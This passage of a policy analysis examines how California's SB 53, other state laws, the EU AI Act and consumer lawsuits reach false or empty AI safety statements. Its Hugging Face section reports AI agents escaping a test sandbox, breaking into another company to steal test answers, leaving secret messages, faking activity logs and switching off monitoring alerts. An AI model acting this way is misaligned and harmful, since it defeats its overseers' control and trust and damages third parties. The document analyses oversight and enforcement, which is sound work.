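| That the difference is material | Messages about the decision to release; expert testimony | The developer and outside witnesses | Nothing more |
| That the good-faith defence fails | Drafts, internal warnings, testimony about who checked the claim | The developer | Nothing more |

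Proof can be difficult even for the top row of the table. A developer can edit a web page, and the act doesn't require it to keep old versions online, so the state needs its own saved copies. The confidential summaries about internal use of models go to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature expressly allowed that office to pass incident reports and employees' reports to other agencies, but did not mention these summaries. To get them, the Attorney General might have to argue that his investigators have the "specific need to know" that the act requires.

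SB 53's only record-keeping rule requires developers to keep redacted information for five years. If a developer blacks out the name of the virus the biologists worked with, it must keep the name. It doesn't have to keep the biologists' notes, the model's answers or the version of the model they tested, because these were never in the document. If it redacts nothing, the rule doesn't apply.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53. It would have required developers to keep the results of their risk assessments and allowed the Attorney General to request unredacted copies of their records, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under SB 53, a developer must archive its test results only if it promised to in its own framework.

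Other laws fill part of the gap. In California it is a crime to destroy evidence knowing that someone is about to produce it in a trial or an authorised investigation, and courts can penalise a party that destroys records when it expects a lawsuit. But these rules help only once the company expects such proceedings. A company that routinely deletes test logs after 90 days could remove the evidence before any outsider doubted its statements.

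Missing records make it harder for the Attorney General to prove what happened and for the developer to prove good faith. A developer that ran a careful test therefore has a good reason to keep the results. One that ran a poor test may prefer not to keep them, because it only needs to prove good faith if the state can prove that the statement was false.

### The power to demand evidence

The Attorney General can demand much of the information that SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose. Sections 11180 to 11191 of the California Government Code let the head of a state department investigate suspected violations, order a company to produce documents and answer written questions, and make witnesses testify under oath. The Attorney General can do this before filing a lawsuit and without proof of a violation. The demand must be reasonably relevant to the investigation and clear enough to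 follow. If the company refuses, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the demand. The company can usually still withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

Duball reported that Attorney General Bonta has already used an investigative subpoena to compel OpenAI to provide more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose. So the state can obtain a developer's files, but it needs a reason to look and staff who know what to ask for. A demand for "all safety tests" might produce a million pages when the biologists' login records from the first two weeks of March might be enough to settle the case in a day.

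The state is still building that expertise. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) describes the Attorney General's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he was setting up an AI accountability programme while investigating xAI over sexually explicit images. The same staff will therefore have to divide their time between catastrophic risk and other AI cases.

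Companies, by contrast, have much of the relevant technical expertise, as Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge, and they compete with the state to hire more experts. Since working on that guide to SB 53, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. ARI predicted that without required outside verification the state would enforce the act only in "fairly egregious cases". That seems likely while experts are scarce and each investigation takes so much of their time.

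### When a wrong conclusion is not a false statement

Even with complete records, the Attorney General may not have a case if the biologists did test the model for two weeks but wrongly concluded that it gives novices no significant help.

Falsity is hard to prove because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question. Developers instead use a *proxy*, a test of something harmless that should go along with the dangerous ability, such as written questions about virology or a laboratory task with a safe microbe. Experts can honestly disagree about how good a proxy is, so one of them can be wrong without having lied. One might think that a model that can answer questions about failed experiments would greatly help novices, because failed experiments are what usually stop them. Another might think that written advice can't replace months of practice at the bench.

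Small samples make falsity even harder to prove. Suppose 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model's help. Eight of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it. The developer writes that it "found no significant help", which is correct in the statistical sense because a gap of three people could easily be due to chance. But the result is also compatible with a large effect, since the usual calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate that runs from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of about 44.

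If a later trial of a thousand people found a rise of 20 points, the developer's conclusion would look badly wrong, but its report of the small trial would still be accurate. The Attorney General would have a stronger case arguing that the sentence was a half-truth, because ordinary readers take "no significant help" to mean "little or no help" and the developer left out how small the trial was.

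A developer accused of misjudging a risk could point to plenty of signs that the field is unsettled. The Assembly committee wrote that the extent of the risk from rogue or deceptive AI was "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts", partly because the evidence was limited. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the legislature passed SB 53 partly to produce more of that evidence. For now, the state has to judge developers' statements without much of it.

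But honest disagreement protects only a developer's conclusions, not its statements of fact, such as how many novices took part, which version of the model they used and how they scored. A developer that ran the trial three times and published only the run with the smallest gap could not defend itself by citing the debate about proxies. The Attorney General should therefore focus on whether the developer described its tests truthfully and completely, and leave others to judge how dangerous the model is where he can.

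### The Hugging Face break-in

A subpoena is useful only if the state already suspects something. Incident reports could alert the state, but SB 53 requires so few of them that the best-known AI security incident of 2026 did not have to be reported.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route outside was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened next, based on OpenAI's account. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. They then broke into Hugging Face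 using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

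At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services gave the state's view that SB 53 did not require a report, Mission Local reported. The kinds of critical safety incident that require harm clearly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining kind was deception of the developer, and KQED explained that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

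That explanation is doubtful. The act excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but METR's investigation found that the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state's conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Stealing the answers to a test may not show that, although the ability to do it is still a concern.

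The definition is deliberately narrow. According to the Assembly committee, one of the late concessions to the bill's opponents was to limit some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable, because an office that received hundreds of trivial reports might miss a serious one. But the definition also excludes serious failures that did little harm, and those are the best evidence of whether a company's description of its safeguards is true.

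Without a mandatory report, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. It gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. Those limits excluded much of the evidence of what the company knew and when, which the Attorney General would need to rebut a good-faith defence.

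An SB 53 report would not have filled the gap by itself, because it has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether the event involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement". But if the act had covered the irregular activity in May, the state would have heard about it by mid-June, several weeks before the attack.

The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This gap becomes evidence of falsity when the company has also told the public that it monitors its models closely or contains them securely, although silence about the other incidents is not itself a false statement.

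The hack also showed that a developer's own records can mislead it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A developer could therefore write "we detected no unauthorised activity" truthfully and in good faith because agents had disabled its monitoring. Once the developer knows agents can do this, repeating the statement without a warning would be hard to defend.

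Other companies may have had similar incidents that nobody outside knows about. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What a violation costs

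SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, a tenth of what an earlier version allowed. That version also scaled fines by the type of violation. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

Whether the penalty deters a company depends partly on how likely the company is to pay it. A simple estimate is:

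**expected penalty = chance of being caught and held liable × number of violations × fine per violation**

Nobody knows how likely a false statement is to lead to a penalty, but the number of steps involved suggests that the chance is low. Suppose the state has a 50% chance of becoming suspicious, then a 70% chance of getting the records, a 70% chance of proving that the company's conduct didn't match its statement, an 80% chance of proving materiality, and a 50% chance of defeating the good-faith defence. Each step is at least as likely as not to succeed, but the chance that all five succeed is just under 10%.

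If a company has a 10% chance of being fined the maximum for each of three violations, its expected penalty is $300,000. That is 0.06% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a company counts as large.

Now suppose that telling the truth would force the company to delay a release, and that avoiding the delay is worth $20 million. The table compares several cases, assuming that the company cares only about money and faces no other costs. All the figures except the two maximum fines are illustrative.

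| Chance of liability | Violations | Fine per violation | Expected penalty | More than $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | $1 million | $300,000 | No |
| 100% | 3 | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| 10% | 3 | $10 million (earlier draft) | $3 million | No |
| 100% | 3 | $10 million (earlier draft) | $30 million | Yes |
| 10% | 200 | $1 million | $20 million | Equal |

Fines of $1 million for each of three violations would not deter this company even if liability were certain. The $10 million maximum would have deterred it only if the chance of liability was above two-thirds. The cut in the fine therefore mattered less than it seems, because the chance of liability would rarely have been that high.

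Whether $20 million is realistic depends on the company's size. It equals about 15 days of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but less than 18 hours of revenue for one with $10 billion. A delayed model would normally postpone only part of a company's revenue. Safety work can be expensive. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

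The penalty deters lies better when they save a company little. If a company could pay biologists $100,000 to run the test without delaying the release, inventing the test would save it $100,000 but carry an expected penalty of $300,000. The fine deters least when an honest result would delay a valuable model, because the company then gains most by lying.

The least certain number in the formula is the count of violations, because the act doesn't say how to count them. A company might publish one false sentence in a system card, repeat it in a blog post and an interview, and leave all three online for a year. The Attorney General could call this three violations, or argue for one per day or even one per reader. There is a precedent for counting people in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), where the California Supreme Court tied the number of violations under the state's consumer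 laws to the number of people who heard false claims from door-to-door encyclopedia sellers.

Counting each reader as a separate violation would turn a trivial fine into a ruinous one, so a court would probably hesitate to do so. SB 53 also penalises a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests counting statements instead. Three violations is a reasonable count for this example, but a developer that repeated the same false claim for twenty models might face twenty or more. If liability were certain, the penalties for twenty violations would match the $20 million.

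### Reputation, contracts and other lawsuits

A sensible company would also consider consequences beyond the fine. A developer caught inventing a safety test could lose customers, staff and the trust of regulators. A business customer that relied on the system card might cancel its contract or sue. Other laws can also offer remedies beyond SB 53's penalty. In the OpenAI case, the Attorney General is asking for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits.

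The aftermath of the Hugging Face hack shows how quickly such costs can build up without any finding under SB 53. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened an investigation and sued within four months, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. One AI executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this requirement might also burden smaller competitors, so OpenAI was not acting only out of contrition, but it evidently felt that it had to respond.

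If these costs arose only when the state proved its case, and it had a 10% chance of doing so, they would need to reach about $197 million to outweigh a $20 million gain. But the public can learn of a false statement without a court ruling. If the chance of exposure were 30%, a loss of about $66 million would be enough. A company with billions in revenue could easily lose that much if several large customers left.

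Reputational damage is an unreliable substitute for a fine, however, because it depends on exposure, which a company can avoid by hiding problems as well as by behaving well. OpenAI's reputation suffered over an incident that the victim had already made public. A developer whose agents escaped and attacked nobody, or attacked someone who never noticed, might reasonably conclude that keeping quiet would best protect its reputation.

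## Which other laws reach an empty or false safety statement?

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, but New York demands more detail and Illinois adds an auditor. The European Union lets a regulator test a model and fine a company for giving a misleading answer. American states have sued OpenAI over its safety claims under ordinary consumer-protection laws, which can apply to a false statement but rarely to an empty one.

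This comparison of the American laws uses the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. The Illinois text is the version the state's Senate passed in May 2026. The House then passed it 110–0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July.

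| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics | Same wording as California | Actual tests, risk reduction and technical records for the most capable models |
| Ban on false statements | Statements to any audience about catastrophic risk or the framework | Same | Same | No ban on false public statements; fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the regulator |
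| Power to demand information or test a model | No special power; general investigative powers only | Same | Same, plus a redacted copy of the audit report | Documents, information and access to the model |
| Audit duty | None | None | Independent audit every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
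| Start dates | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market; powers and fines 2 August 2026 |

### New York's demand for detail

New York's legislature kept a requirement that large developers describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's removed similar wording. A New York court could therefore reject the sentence "We assess risks where appropriate, using thresholds informed by expert judgement" without deciding what the word "protocol" implies.

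The difference matters more for the slightly fuller entry, which names a team and a decision-maker but not the thresholds. That entry would probably satisfy SB 53, but in New York the Attorney General could argue that the developer has not described "in detail" how it defines its thresholds if readers can't tell what they are. Five pages on the developer's committees would not make up for a single sentence on thresholds, because each topic needs its own detail.

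Like California, New York sets no level of safety, so a lenient threshold described in great detail would comply.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services could settle some of these arguments by issuing rules. The legislature also let it consider further reporting or publication requirements, and gave sending frameworks to the office as an example. Large developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's running costs, which improves its chances of hiring people who can read the frameworks critically.

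It is unclear whether California's Office of Emergency Services may give the Attorney General the confidential summaries of risks from models that a company uses internally. New York's office may share these summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate, so an invented test in a summary could reach the official who can sue over it. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, but defines an incident just as narrowly.

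New York's requirement for detail could also help California. Frameworks are public, so a company is unlikely to write a detailed framework for New York and a vague one for California when both cover the same models. If it publishes one framework for both states, California's Attorney General can hold it to the details. A company could avoid this by publishing two, but it would then have to explain which one its staff follow.

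### The auditor in Illinois

Illinois kept California's looser word "approaches", so its law is no better at preventing empty frameworks. Its main addition is an annual audit, which no other state requires. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

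The audit covers every requirement in the same section of the act, including the ban on false and misleading statements, so an auditor must check more than whether the developer published a framework and followed it. If a transparency report describes two weeks of tests by outside biologists, and the developer has no contract, logs or notes for those tests, the auditor should at least ask why.

An audit is much less useful when a developer promises almost nothing in its safety statement, because the auditor has very little to check. The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, not whether its safety measures are adequate.

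The state does not automatically see everything the auditor finds. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act lets officials see the report on request, but still "with redactions". The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, so an investigator could demand it later if they found a reason to in the unredacted parts.

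Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare a developer's claims across models. But a statement like "no significant risk" is no more informative in a machine-readable format.

The act takes effect in two stages, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. During 2027, a large developer must publish transparency reports and may not make false statements, but Illinois law does not yet require it to have a framework. This gap matters less because the largest companies already need frameworks in California. The Illinois penalty clause covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the Attorney General might argue that this includes a framework written for California. The developer would have a good reply, since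 the legislature chose to start the duty to comply in 2028.

New York and Illinois both raise the maximum fine after the first violation. Suppose a company makes three false statements and a court treats the second and third as later violations. The maximum would be $7 million in each of those states, compared with $3 million in California. Maximum fines in all three states would total $17 million. Avoiding a delayed release might be worth $20 million to the company, which is still more than the fines, even if the company were certain to be held liable.

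### How the European Union checks what it is told

The AI Act regulates what AI providers do more than how they describe it. It has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, belongs in this category. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it from theft. It must also keep technical records of the tests and their results. A provider that published a policy but tested nothing would break the law even if the policy contained no false sentence.

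Most of this information goes to regulators, not the public. The AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't make them publish their safety tests. It also has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks, though EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices.

The Commission's AI Office can check a provider's safety work in several steps. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the four articles of the act that took practical effect together on 2 August 2026:

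- **Article 91** lets the office request the provider's technical records and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- **Article 92** lets it evaluate the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
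- **Article 93** lets it require the provider to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101** lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives a bad answer, or refuses access.

Suppose the AI Office doubts a system card that describes two weeks of tests by outside biologists, and asks the developer for the contract, the access logs and the biologists' report. If the developer ignores a binding demand, invents a report or leaves out unfavorable pages, it risks a fine for that alone. The Commission would not have to prove that the original claim misled the public or was material to anyone's decisions.

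If the developer admits that there was no test, it has answered truthfully. The AI Act does not penalise the false sentence in the system card as such, but the admission would be strong evidence that the developer had not evaluated its model properly. California, by contrast, can penalise the false public statement but has no special power to obtain the records that would show it was false.

The European fine is also large enough to influence a rich company. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million. Even a 10% chance of paying the maximum would make the expected fine $30 million, a hundred times that in the earlier Californian example. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so the fine for a minor error in an answer would be far smaller.

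### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The AI Act leaves open how a provider should assess and reduce systemic risk, but the Code of Practice fills in much of the detail for companies that sign it. A signatory to its safety and security chapter writes a framework that defines risk tiers by a model's abilities and explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory gives the AI Office this framework, as well as a report on each model before the model goes on the market. In many cases it must also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when it can't find a qualified one.

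The code also requires signatories to keep their safety documentation for at least ten years after a model reaches the market, which SB 53 does not. A company that deleted its test logs after 90 days would have trouble meeting that commitment.

Breaking the code does not in itself violate the AI Act. But a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate its compliance another way, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing the code does not protect a company that gives the AI Office a misleading answer.

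OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Because OpenAI signed, the code could be relevant to the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI published no risk tiers for its recent models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four kinds of risk that the code requires signatories to assess. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have to explain that to regulators in the EU as well as in California. If it assigned them and sent them to the AI Office in confidence, its position would be much stronger in the EU than in California.

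### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty providers (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency.

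The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

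SB 53 leaves this sort of follow-up to a formal investigation. A company can choose what to put in a blog post, but it has less control once an official compares the post with a list of missing documents.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, there is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model under Article 92, ordered a recall or fined a provider. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of public action is weak evidence about whether it will use these powers.

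A small staff also seriously limits the office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. That is about one for each provider that received a letter, and some of those providers have hundreds of people working on safety and security.

The other limitation is legal. Bot Mutiny notes that experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, partly because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The attack on Hugging Face involved experimental models in a test. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that a test which broke into another company's computers took place in such conditions. It could also argue that the incident casts doubt on the provider's safeguards for related models already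 on sale.

The office also cannot ask about an incident it hasn't heard of. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Every American state prohibits deceptive business practices. These laws don't mention frontier models, but a state can use them without waiting for an AI statute.

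Florida did so on 1 June 2026, when it sued five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) invokes the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, among other laws. It attacks a wide range of statements:

- OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission".
- Posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.
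- Advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm, repair cars or manage someone's health, without a warning that it can be wrong.
- Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

Some of these statements are stronger targets than others. A court might well dismiss the first and last as puffery, since nobody can measure whether safety is core to a mission. The assurances to parents are much more specific, and a parent could reasonably rely on them. The complaint about advertisements depends on an omission. Consumer law can reach an advertisement that leaves out an important limitation, but SB 53's bans do not cover an omission by itself.

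Florida supports its case mainly with evidence from outside the company. It cites a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that found wild falsehoods, including conspiracy theories about school shootings, and an international study that found AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about the news. Its claims about Altman's character rely on a magazine article based on interviews with more than a hundred people. The complaint also describes conversations between ChatGPT and minors who had suicidal thoughts, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

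The conversations with minors are the most relevant evidence about the claim of teenagers' safety. The news study is less relevant because it covered several chatbots and its questions had little to do with protecting children. It is better evidence against advertisements that portray ChatGPT as reliable, but an error about world events does not show that the product is bad at planning a harvest.

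Florida could gather this evidence without OpenAI's help because millions of people use ChatGPT and can save what it tells them. Outsiders can't check in the same way whether biologists tested an unreleased model. The Attorney General alleges OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge but everything else "upon information and belief", meaning he believes it and expects to prove it later. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. He will need OpenAI's own files to prove this more serious accusation.

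### The eight suits of October 2026

Other states were already investigating OpenAI. On 12 June, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from the company on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In August, the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack also told it to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

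Six of those fifteen states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) then sued OpenAI on 14 October, as did Arizona and West Virginia, each in its own courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so strict enforcement against AI companies is not confined to Democratic states such as California.

The states suing OpenAI allege that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Their evidence includes AI agents that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho alleged "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Most of the allegations, however, concern harm to users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and violence.

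This part of the case overlaps with SB 53, because a false assurance about testing or control can also be a false statement about catastrophic risk. The states still have to connect the evidence to the statement. An agent's escape from a test shows that one test environment was insecure, but not that OpenAI failed to test the version of ChatGPT that consumers use. The escape could contradict the company's assurances about ChatGPT only if they were broad enough to cover test environments too.

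OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system is perfect, and that it will keep improving its safeguards. In August, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls and stronger restrictions. On the agents, it says it is reviewing misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July incident. It would also prefer industry-wide rules to lawsuits against one company.

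Much of this answer concerns what OpenAI does now. If an assurance was false in 2025, improving the product by August 2026 does not make it true, though the improvement may persuade a court that it need not order changes. The improvement is also disputed. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that some of the new protections for teenagers did not work as intended.

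### How these claims differ from claims under SB 53

Consumer law covers far more subjects than SB 53, including a chatbot's effect on teenagers, and it applies to companies of any size. But courts typically judge a statement by whether it was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to them.

A false sentence about a biology test, deep in a 200-page system card, might not be material under consumer law, because few consumers read system cards and few people choose a chatbot because of how little it would help a novice make a pathogen. The main exception is business customers, who may study a system card before signing a contract. The same sentence could still be clearly material under SB 53, which is meant to inform the government and the public.

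Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework violates the law even if nobody read the framework. In a consumer protection case, the state would have to show that the framework made a promise to consumers, or that the company misled them by advertising that it followed the framework.

Consumer law is weakest against an empty statement. It generally does not require a company to publish its capability thresholds or describe how it tests for them. A company that says only "we test where appropriate" has probably deceived nobody. The state might call leaving out these details a misleading omission, but only if the company had created an impression that the missing facts would correct.

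The remedies are usually stronger, however. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages, a court order and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Reaching $20 million at that rate would take 2,000 violations, a small number if a court counts each user who saw a false claim. Florida's law also lets the state hold executives liable if they directed or knowingly permitted the deception, whereas SB 53 penalizes the developer.

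Consumer cases that states bring together can produce much larger sums. Fortune reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over social media addiction. That case took years and concerned harm to children on a vast scale, so it is a poor guide to what a misleading system card would cost. But it helps explain why a company might fear a coalition of states more than a $1 million fine.

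The choice of law also affects what the state has to prove about the company's state of mind. In Florida, a civil penalty requires a wilful violation, but a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. This test resembles the reasonableness requirement in SB 53's good-faith exception, except that in Florida the state has to prove that the company should have known.

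### What a federal law would leave

Congress could remove many of the state duties. The Trump administration has pressed it to do so, as the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws with a light-touch national framework. Neither step cancels SB 53, because an executive order or a recommendation cannot by itself override a valid state law.

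A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would displace state laws on model development for three years. Lawmakers circulate discussion drafts for comment, so its wording may change before anyone votes on it.

The duties to write a framework, follow it and report on new models would be the most exposed to pre-emption, because they regulate how a company develops and releases a model. If the pre-emption began in mid-2027, it would last until mid-2030 and prevent at least the first two annual audits in Illinois, where the timing would matter most. New York's law would have been in force for about six months when the pre-emption began.

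The states' bans on false statements are harder to classify. A state could argue that such a ban regulates what a company tells the public, not how it develops a model. The company would reply that the ban is part of a law about frontier models and applies only to their developers. Even if the ban survived, it would be much less useful, because a developer with no duty to publish a framework or a transparency report could say less.

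General consumer-protection laws should be safer from pre-emption, because they apply to car dealers as well as chatbot companies. Pre-emption could still give OpenAI a new argument in the cases brought by Florida and the eight other states. The company might concede that a state can punish a false advertisement but object to a court order telling it how to test its models. The Federal Trade Commission could also still act against deceptive claims under federal law.

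European law would not change. An American company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU would still have to test it and answer the AI Office truthfully, although the American public might never see the answers.

How much the public would lose from pre-emption depends on what Congress puts in place of the state duties. The CSIS analysis finds that the main elements of the state laws are already inspiring a possible federal bill. A federal duty to publish a detailed framework, with a regulator able to demand the evidence behind it, would be stronger than SB 53. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without creating such a duty, there would still be several ways to punish a developer for inventing a safety test, but hardly any way to make developers describe the tests they actually run.

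## What do older disclosure laws show about empty compliance?

SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured how often developers publish empty or false statements under it. Researchers have measured this for several older laws that require companies to describe their own conduct. Under most of these laws, many companies published nothing or very little, although it is often hard to tell an evasive company from one that the law did not cover.

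### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

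Under Local Law 144, an auditor compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The "impact ratio" for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can therefore post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the law, much as a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a very lenient threshold.

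For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much their recruiters relied on it. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't see how it decided. An employer with no visible audit might also use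 no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website.

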